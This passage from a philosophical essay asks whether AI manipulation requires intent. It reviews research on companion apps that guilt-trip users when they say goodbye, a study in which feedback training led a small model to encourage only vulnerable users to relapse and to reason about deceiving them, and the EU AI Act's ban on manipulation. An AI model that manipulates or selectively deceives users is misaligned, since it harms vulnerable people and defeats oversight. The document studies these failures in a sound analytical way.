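The proposal is also circular, because designers can't take care to avoid manipulative replies unless they already know which replies are manipulative. They need another definition to identify those replies, and an influence-centred one would be the most practical, since they can read the replies and ask users how they felt. Whether designers took care is then a good standard for blaming them, but it doesn't define manipulation.

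### Could the model have the intention itself?

If a language model can have intentions, the learned reply might count as manipulation by the model even under Noggle's 1996 definition. Carroll and colleagues address this by distinguishing what a system has an incentive to do from what it intends.

Roughly, a system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward during training. To find incentives, researchers can draw a causal diagram that links the system's decisions, the things those decisions affect, and the reward. If a path leads from the decisions through some feature of the user to the reward, the system has an incentive to influence that feature. In the learned case, the reply affects the user's guilt, which affects whether she stays, which affects the reward. In the written case, there may be no such path, because the company may have rewarded the model only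 for following instructions.

An incentive to manipulate doesn't guarantee that an AI system will do so, because the training may have been too short or the model may have learned another way to earn a high reward. An incentive isn't necessary either, because an untrained system with random parameters could, by an enormous fluke, behave as manipulatively as possible.

Carroll and colleagues therefore add intent. They count a system as intending a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They say that they are not making claims about minds or moral status, and that designers remain responsible for what they build.

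Henry Ashton, one of the co-authors, has proposed a more definite test based on criminal law. A system intends to bring about a result through an action if:

- it could have acted differently;
- it is able to observe when the result occurs;
- it foresees that the action will cause the result; and
- the result is beneficial for the system.

Suppose the result is that Leila stays. The model could certainly have produced a different reply. It can also observe that she has stayed, in the sense that it receives her next message, though it receives nothing if she leaves.

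The third condition is more difficult. If asked, a current language model would probably answer that a plea like this keeps some people chatting. That isn't enough to show that such a prediction helped produce the reply, just as a person's knowing something doesn't show that they are using it at a given moment.

It is also unclear what would benefit the model. During training, the reward increased when users stayed, but after training the model receives nothing if Leila stays another twenty minutes. Training may have left it with a goal that it still pursues, just as people still like sugar when they have plenty to eat. But that explanation assumes the model has goals, which is part of what we wanted to find out.

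Ashton's conditions also seem to count welcome side effects as intended. Suppose a man drives to work because the trains are on strike. He knows driving will also get him home earlier, and he is glad of that. He meets all four conditions for intending to get home earlier, though he would have driven anyway. Likewise, if the plea makes Leila feel guilty and her guilt is useful, a system could "intend" the guilt without having chosen the reply for that purpose.

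Under Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner's test, which Carroll and colleagues also describe, an action counts as intended only if it was at least as good as every alternative, given how the system represents the world and what it prefers. This handles the chance reply well. If the model's training favoured polite goodbyes, a polite goodbye would have been better by the model's own standard, so it didn't intend the plea. But using either test requires knowing what the system expects and prefers, which nobody can simply look up in a language model.

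Planning also becomes a more plausible explanation if the system responds to change in ways that keep or increase its influence on somebody. Suppose Leila writes that guilt trips don't work on her. If the app then hints at a secret, and flatters her when that fails, it is behaving as Joan would if she wanted her nephew to visit. If its replies change only after the company has retrained it on new data, the company's training process is revising the model, rather than the model adapting on its own.

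Passing all these tests would show only that the model aims to keep Leila chatting. That might be enough for Baron, but Noggle's 1996 definition also requires the model to aim to make her feel more guilt than it thinks she should. A three-year-old couldn't meet that requirement. A language model can easily produce a sensible paragraph explaining that nobody should feel guilty about leaving a chatbot, but we don't know whether anything corresponding to that paragraph guides the model when it produces the plea.

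Whether this could count as a real intention depends partly on what intentions are. Some philosophers think a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. On this view, a model that persistently found new ways to keep people chatting could intend to keep them chatting. Others also require internal states that represent the goal and produce the behaviour. Carroll and colleagues cite some evidence that AI systems have internal representations, from research in which language models trained only on records of a board game appeared to represent the positions on the board. But a model could represent the board without having a plan to win. Carroll and colleagues also warn that an AI system may divide up the world differently from us, so its planning might not look like planning to influence a person, even if it has that effect. A model could therefore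 have a plan that researchers fail to recognise when they examine it.

Even if a companion model is only playing a character, the model, or the company behind it, may still be using that character to keep Leila. An actor who plays Iago doesn't manipulate anyone, because the Othello he deceives is also a character. Leila is a real person, and confidence tricksters manipulate real people by playing characters.

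We could avoid these questions by requiring only that a manipulative system act as if it were trying to influence people, but a definition based on behaviour alone is inadequate, at least for deception. Suppose a travel assistant tells everyone that the last train leaves at eleven, when it leaves at ten. Its timetable may be out of date, or it may have the correct timetable but have been rewarded in training when stranded passengers booked taxis. Its answers are the same in both cases, but we are tempted to call them deception only in the second. According to Carroll and colleagues, definitions of deception generally require that the deceiver intend to cause a belief that the deceiver thinks is false. To tell the two cases apart, we would have to look at the information the assistant had, or give it the correct timetable and see whether its answer changed.

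The same objection applies to manipulation if it requires an intention to lead astray, because we would need to know what guilt the model considers appropriate. The objection is weaker against the other definitions. To apply the explanatory condition, we need the history of the reply as well as the transcript, but not the model's beliefs. If we look at the influence alone, we need to know only what the reply does to Leila.

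### What companion apps reply to goodbyes

Replies like Leila's are common. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six companion apps. They had another language model, GPT-4o, play a user who exchanged four pairs of messages with the app and then said goodbye. They collected 200 replies from each app, and two people independently judged whether each was emotionally manipulative.

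The rates were 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.ai and 13.5 for Chai, or 374 of 1,000 replies across the five apps. The sixth app, Flourish, whose makers present it as a wellness app, produced none. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the chatbot would suffer, or hinted at something the user would miss.

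The judges saw only the replies, so of our five definitions, their method comes closest to the influence-alone definition. But GPT-4o played the user in this part of the study, so no person felt the replies' effects, and the judges were estimating how such replies would affect one.

In a separate experiment, De Freitas and colleagues measured what people did after saying goodbye to a companion called Jessie. The final sample, after a few exclusions, was 1,161 American adults who had each chatted with Jessie for fifteen minutes. Jessie answered their goodbye with either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones, chosen at random. The one most like Leila's was, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" People who got it sent an average of 0.93 further messages and stayed for 42 seconds, compared with 0.23 messages and 16 seconds after the neutral reply. A hint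 that Jessie had one more thing to say had a much larger effect, averaging 3.60 messages and 98 seconds.

The plea's effect apparently didn't come from guilt. Participants rated how guilty, angry, curious and entertained they had felt, and guilt didn't account for the effect of any of the replies. Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, and anger helped to explain why people sent more messages after each of the five manipulative replies. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued, and about three quarters of the participants had said again that they were leaving. Many of the extra messages were therefore second goodbyes, often polite ones.

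If the machine's needy plea annoys Leila and she types "I said I'm going to bed", her annoyance is reasonable and she has made no obvious mistake. The plea therefore doesn't manipulate her under the influence-alone definition, even though it has kept her for another minute. Klenk could still call it manipulation, as he does when a politician provokes his opponents into justified anger.

The experiment may underestimate guilt. The participants had known Jessie for fifteen minutes and said goodbye because the researchers told them to. Someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year might feel much worse about leaving. De Freitas and colleagues note that guilt usually depends on an established relationship.

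They also leave open whether these replies came from the developers' instructions, from optimisation or from an unplanned effect of training. Hints about something the user would miss worked best by far at getting users to send more messages after a goodbye, but they made up only about 16 per cent of the manipulative replies, while suggestions that the user was leaving too soon made up 34 per cent. If the apps had learned simply to maximise those messages, we would expect the hints to dominate. The figures are therefore at least as consistent with imitation of clingy people as with learning from engagement. This evidence is weak, however, because companies may care more about whether users return the next day, and regular users may react differently from the participants.

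The result for Flourish bears on whether the other apps' designers took enough care, though it doesn't reveal the origin of those apps' replies either. Flourish got through 200 goodbyes without a single manipulative reply, so the other apps could probably have done much better. Finding the problem took only a few hundred short conversations, so a company that has never run such a check has little basis for saying that nobody could have known.

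A last experiment counts against making concealment part of the definition. De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 adults one of the replies and asked how manipulative it seemed. All five manipulative replies scored higher than a neutral one. Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably has to be covert, and that someone who knows about an influence and doesn't accept it is coerced instead. But a user who sees exactly what the plea is for, and resents it, can still close the app. It is more natural to say that the app is clumsily trying to manipulate her.

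### A model that learns whom to target

Researchers can more easily tell that a reply came from training when they did the training themselves. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to produce more of the replies that users rated highly and fewer of those they rated badly. Other language models simulated the users. In one setting, the simulated users told the model about a temptation, such as going back to drugs, and some gave good ratings to replies that encouraged them to give in.

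The model gave mostly harmless answers at first, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging these users. It did so even when only 2 per cent of the users rewarded encouragement, and it continued to give the rest suitable advice. It told the two groups apart by hints in their descriptions, for example that someone was gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot.

The researchers controlled the ratings, so we know why the harmful replies became common. The study therefore fits the second part of the explanatory condition very well. It can't test the first part, because there were no people whose rational decision-making the replies could bypass. The study shows that if a minority of users is vulnerable, training selects replies that win their approval, but it doesn't show how real users would rate such replies.

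The results also show that a check of average behaviour can easily miss manipulation. When 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable, the trained model did no worse than the original on standard tests for toxic language and for telling people what they want to hear. An audit like the one of the companion apps, in which GPT-4o played an ordinary user, could have the same weakness if an app gives its worst replies only to lonely people.

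The model's replies varied with the person in just the way that kept its ratings high. This targeting could reflect intent, or only a fixed habit of responding to certain descriptions of users in a certain way. A better test would be whether the model changed course, without further training, when a supposedly gullible user began to object.

Williams and colleagues looked for more direct evidence by having the model write out its reasoning before it replied. The model nearly always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, even when the facts made this absurd. Its reasoning also quite often included deceiving or manipulating the user for their supposed good, but openly harmful motives were rare.

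Williams and colleagues warn against taking this reasoning at face value, since earlier research suggests that what a model writes may not reflect how it arrives at its answer. They compare it to motivated reasoning in people, who find justifications for what they were already inclined to do. Joan's sincere denial was weak evidence about her motives, and a model's account of its own may be weaker still. If the reasoning were accurate, the model would sometimes resemble Noggle's sincere zealot. When it judged drugs to be good for someone and said so, it would not be leading him astray by its own standards. If it planned to deceive him for his own good, it would be leading him astray, because it would be trying to give him a belief that it took to be false.

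### Counting tactics and measuring effects

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger study, with real people, that examined a model's tactics separately from their effects. The researchers ran nine experiments for Google DeepMind with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Most participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics with one group. For another group, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. A third group read cards with slanted information instead of talking to the model.

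Another language model then searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of replies when the model being tested had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when it had only the goal.

Using more tactics did not reliably increase influence. On public policy, both versions of the model changed people's views more than the cards did, but the two versions did not differ significantly. When instructed to manipulate, however, the model strengthened more people's existing preferences about investments and reversed more people's preferences about supplements. Participants whose conversations contained appeals to guilt or fear were less likely to move in the model's direction. The model may have used these appeals when someone was already resisting, so this doesn't prove that they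 backfire.

Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as deliberately getting around or weakening someone's capacity to reason, but neither of their measures tests whether anything was deliberate. Counting tactics identifies manipulation by a list of methods, an approach Noggle rejected in 1996, and would treat Barnhill's guilt trip and her guilt talk alike. For the count to match the influence-alone definition, the judge would have to decide whether each appeal was warranted as well as whether it occurred.

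Measuring changes of mind has the opposite weakness, since good arguments change people's minds too. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call the effect "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy. Researchers could separate manipulation from good argument by asking participants, under Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions, whether they still endorse the choices they made after talking to the model.

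The two groups who talked to the model correspond roughly to different origins of Leila's reply. The instructions to manipulate are like the manager's extra line. The model that had only a goal is more relevant to the dispute about intention, because it sometimes used guilt or fear although nobody told it to. The experiment does not show whether it used these tactics in order to reach the goal, because no group discussed the same policies with a model that had no goal. Such a model might also bring up frightening facts in 8.8 per cent of its replies, simply because people often do when they discuss politics. If the rate fell sharply without the goal, that would be evidence that the model uses the tactics because of its goal, which both Baron's proposal and the explanatory condition would need.

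## Do laws against manipulation require intent?

A regulator who received a complaint about Leila's companion app would know no more about the model's intentions than the researchers did, but she would have to decide the case anyway. In the European Union she would turn to Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which dates from 2024. It covers AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, divides the ban into four conditions:

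- Someone places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. This means that they appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
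- The distorted behaviour causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A system must meet all four, and there must be a plausible causal link between the techniques, the behaviour and the harm. Leila lost only twenty minutes, so the ban would not apply to her case, no matter how the reply came about. Let's suppose instead that the app pleads with her every night for a year, and that she sleeps four hours a night because of it and becomes seriously ill.

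### "Purposefully" and "the effect"

The third condition clearly doesn't require an intention, because an effect is enough. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's original proposal covered only systems intended to change behaviour, and lawmakers added effects later. To meet the condition, the regulator has to show either an objective, meaning what somebody or something was aiming at, or an effect, meaning that the pleas impair users' decisions or are likely to.

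But the regulator also has to prove the second condition, which includes the word "purposefully". On a strict reading, a person must have chosen the manipulative technique on purpose. The word "effect" would still matter, since it would cover a manager who tells the model to use guilt and wrongly expects users to find this endearing. The regulator would need his instruction, or an email explaining it, as evidence. On this reading, she could act against the app if the pleas were written into its instructions, but not if the model had learned them without anyone noticing.

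On a looser reading, "purposefully" describes the technique rather than a person's state of mind. The regulator would then have to show how the pleas influence people and why the system produces them. She could use the company's training records, even if nobody there had thought about guilt.

It is also unclear whether "purposefully" applies only to manipulative techniques, since grammatically it could apply to deceptive ones too. The Commission lists the two separately and explains that deceptive techniques need only have the objective or effect of deceiving people. The Article does not require subliminal techniques to be purposeful. The strict reading would therefore require proof of purpose for guilt-tripping someone, but not for showing them an image too briefly to notice.

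### The Commission's answer

The Commission takes the looser reading. Its guidelines describe purposefully manipulative techniques as those that are "designed or objectively aim" to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy. Intent is sufficient but not necessary for the third condition. The ban also covers systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". A system might learn manipulative techniques because its training data contain many examples of them, or because the people whose feedback trains it rate them highly.

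The Commission explains how a system can have an objective that nobody gave it by pointing to the Act's definition of AI, which refers to "explicit or implicit objectives". This explanation fits the learned version of Leila's app well, since training rewarded the model for keeping people in the conversation, but it is less convincing for a model that has only imitated clingy people, because it is hard to see what objective, even an implicit one, its pleas would serve. The Commission includes that case too, which goes further than most of the philosophical definitions clearly do.

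The Commission exempts manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", provided the company has taken appropriate precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. When two companies' apps each produced one plea by chance, it seemed strange to call only the untested app manipulative. But if both pleas had led to serious harm, it would not be strange to fine only the company that had skipped the tests. The exception therefore makes more sense as a rule about whom to fine than as an account of what "purposefully manipulative" means.

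Precautions also matter in one of the Commission's examples. A well-being chatbot, meant to help people live healthily, encourages some users to exercise without rest or water, which could cause a heart attack. The Commission says that if the provider had not taken suitable measures to prevent this, the ban would apply even though the provider did not intend it. But a provider isn't responsible for what it could neither control nor reasonably foresee, such as a user's depression over events in her own life.

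A company could object that "purposefully" adds almost nothing if effects and precautions decide the matter, and that lawmakers presumably included the word for a reason. The company could also quote the Commission's advice to interpret the bans in Article 5 narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines, which can reach 35 million euros or, for a business, 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover if that is more.

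The Act's preamble gives some support to both sides. Under *Recital 29*, a company need not intend to cause significant harm. But the recital also says that "it may not be possible to assume" an intention to distort behaviour when the distortion comes from outside factors that the company could not control or foresee. This caveat would be odd if an intention to distort behaviour never mattered, though it may just be a clumsy way of excusing companies for accidents.

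Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle this. The Commission acknowledged in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) that its interpretation isn't binding. The court may have to wait for a case. In another post in its series, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that a year after the bans took effect in February 2025, no authority had announced any action under them.

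The EU amended Article 5 in July 2026 to deal with fake intimate images and child sexual abuse material. The preamble to the amendment, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is much clearer about states of mind. A provider may not market a system that is intended to produce such material, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly does so and lacks adequate safeguards. People who use a system break the new ban only if they use it for that purpose, so generating an image by accident doesn't count. Lawmakers can therefore make liability depend on purpose for some people and on a failure to take reasonable care for others, but they did not draw this distinction when they banned manipulation.

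### Can a machine's purpose be defined?

While the Act was still a draft, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, proposed a definition of manipulation, taken from Carroll and colleagues, that would give "purposefully" a meaning without requiring anyone to know another's thoughts. A regulator would look for an incentive in the system's training, test for intent with Ashton's conditions, and ask whether the influence was covert, meaning that people were largely unaware of the specific ways the system was trying to change them.

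The intent requirement excludes the chance reply. The learned reply meets the incentive requirement and may meet the intent requirement, but it is hardly covert, since Leila can see that the app is pleading with her to stay. Franklin and colleagues mention guilt trips as manipulation that people can see through, and they treat covertness as a useful but sometimes misleading sign of manipulation. Their final recommendation is still to look for highly covert actions. By contrast, Recital 29 of the finished Act includes techniques that people notice but can't resist.

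A manager who instructs a model to make users feel guilty is an obvious culprit, but a model trained only to follow instructions may have no incentive to change anyone. Read literally, a definition of manipulation that requires the system to have such an incentive would not cover the manager. A regulator who used it would have to examine the people who deploy a system as well as the system itself.

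Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, notes that courts and patent offices have refused to recognise AI systems as inventors, and suspects that a court would likewise treat a chatbot as a tool with no intentions of its own. But he thinks we can attribute an intention to a chatbot based on its designer's aims, its stated purpose, its user's aims or its foreseeable effects.

The app-store description of the companion app Replika promises that users can "form an actual emotional connection". Krook infers that its designers directly intend users to become attached to it, and adds that they may indirectly intend to hold users' attention for long periods. The idea of indirect intent comes from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who imagined a hunter shooting at a deer knowing he is also likely to hit the king.

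The product description is reasonable evidence of what the designers wanted, but not that they wanted to achieve it by manipulation, since a good listener also forms emotional connections with people. Bentham's hunter doesn't aim to kill the king, just as Wilma doesn't aim to kill the other passengers when she blows up the aeroplane. There may be good reason for the law to punish people as severely for deaths they expected as for deaths they wanted, but expecting a death is still different from wanting it.

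Foreseeable effects are further still from intention, because an effect can be foreseeable when nobody has foreseen it. Krook argues that the Act nevertheless treats intention as reasonable foreseeability, so that a developer counts as having intended an outcome if it was foreseeable, and he calls the resulting argument circular. He relies on a recital in the 2023 draft. The final recital doesn't quite support him, because it concerns when we should not assume an intention. It doesn't follow that we should assume one whenever an effect was foreseeable. It would be simpler to say, as the Commission does, that the ban doesn't require intent, and that foreseeability matters in deciding whether a company was careful enough.

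Krook tests these ideas on the case of a Belgian man who killed himself in 2023 after six weeks of intense conversations with a chatbot called Eliza, which had reinforced his despair about the climate. Krook thinks it would be extremely hard to prove that the chatbot had purposefully manipulated him. Its makers wanted to offer an engaging, friendly experience, and his death didn't serve their interest in keeping his attention.

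Nobody has to prove that the makers intended the harm, so that last point matters less than it seems to. Even a strict reading of the second condition would require only that they had deliberately used manipulative techniques to keep him talking. Foreseeability is easier to establish now that such cases are public knowledge. But a regulator would still have to show that the conversations caused the death of a man who was already in despair.

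### Consumer law

European consumer law has dealt with a similar problem for much longer. The 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading and aggressive practices that can lead consumers to make purchases they would not otherwise have made. According to the European Commission's guidelines, an authority does not have to prove that a practice changed anyone's decision, only that it is likely to affect the average consumer, whom the directive describes as reasonably well informed, observant and careful. Even accurate information can be misleading if a trader presents it in a distorting way.

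This test applies well to the gym's joining form, on which a mistake left the box for a twelve-month contract ticked. An authority would ask whether a reasonably careful person was likely to miss the tick and sign up for a year. It wouldn't need to find out who made the mistake, or whether the owners kept the form because it brought in money. In this respect the consumer test is closest to the influence-alone definition, although it compares people's decisions with what they would otherwise have done, not with ideal guilt or fear.

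The Commission uses the directive as a model for interpreting "materially distorting" in the AI Act, but the directive covers purchasing decisions and doesn't require significant harm. It might therefore apply if guilt led Leila to renew her subscription for a month, a loss far too small for the AI Act to cover.

A test based on the average consumer works poorly for systems that treat each user differently, such as the model that learned to give harmful encouragement only to vulnerable simulated users. The Commission therefore allows authorities enforcing the AI Act to consider specific individuals when manipulation is highly personalised. This brings back some of the questions that the average-consumer test avoids, such as how much guilt Leila would have felt without the app's encouragement.

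### Why a law and a definition can differ

If the law required someone at a company to intend the manipulation, companies would have a reason not to check what their models say. A company that never read its model's goodbye messages would be legally safer than one that read them, noticed the guilt trips and hesitated over what to do. Under a rule about effects and precautions, companies would have a reason to run tests, and regulators would not have to work out what hundreds of employees knew or decide whether a language model can have intentions.

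Lawmakers also want to act before anyone is hurt. The AI Act works partly like a product safety law, and a company can break its ban on manipulative systems just by putting one on the market. There may be no victim yet, so it is most useful to ask what the system is likely to do to people. A regulator can order a company to withdraw an app without accusing anyone of being a manipulator.

The comparison with product safety isn't perfect, because a fine of 35 million euros looks a lot like blame. One could reasonably use an app's effects to decide whether the company must change it, and the company's intentions or carelessness to decide how much it should pay. Intention would then matter legally without being part of what manipulation is.

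Laws can also add conditions that aren't part of the definition of manipulation. The AI Act's ban requires significant harm, but a guilt trip that wastes only twenty minutes of someone's time can still be manipulation. And a ban can be broader than the wrong it is meant to prevent. A speed limit applies even on an empty road, where driving fast may endanger nobody, because a simple rule prevents more accidents than a rule against dangerous driving alone. Similarly, lawmakers could ban every design likely to impair people's decisions while believing that only some of those designs are manipulative.

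The wording of a law is still some evidence of how people use a word. If all manipulation were purposeful, "purposefully manipulative" would be as redundant as "unmarried bachelor", so the phrase suggests that its drafters thought manipulation could happen without a purpose. But this is weak evidence, because legal drafters often include redundant words to be safe. The Commission also writes of systems that manipulate people although no human intends it, but it does so to explain which systems the ban covers. It would have had the same reason to write this if it believed that such systems manipulate people only in a loose sense.
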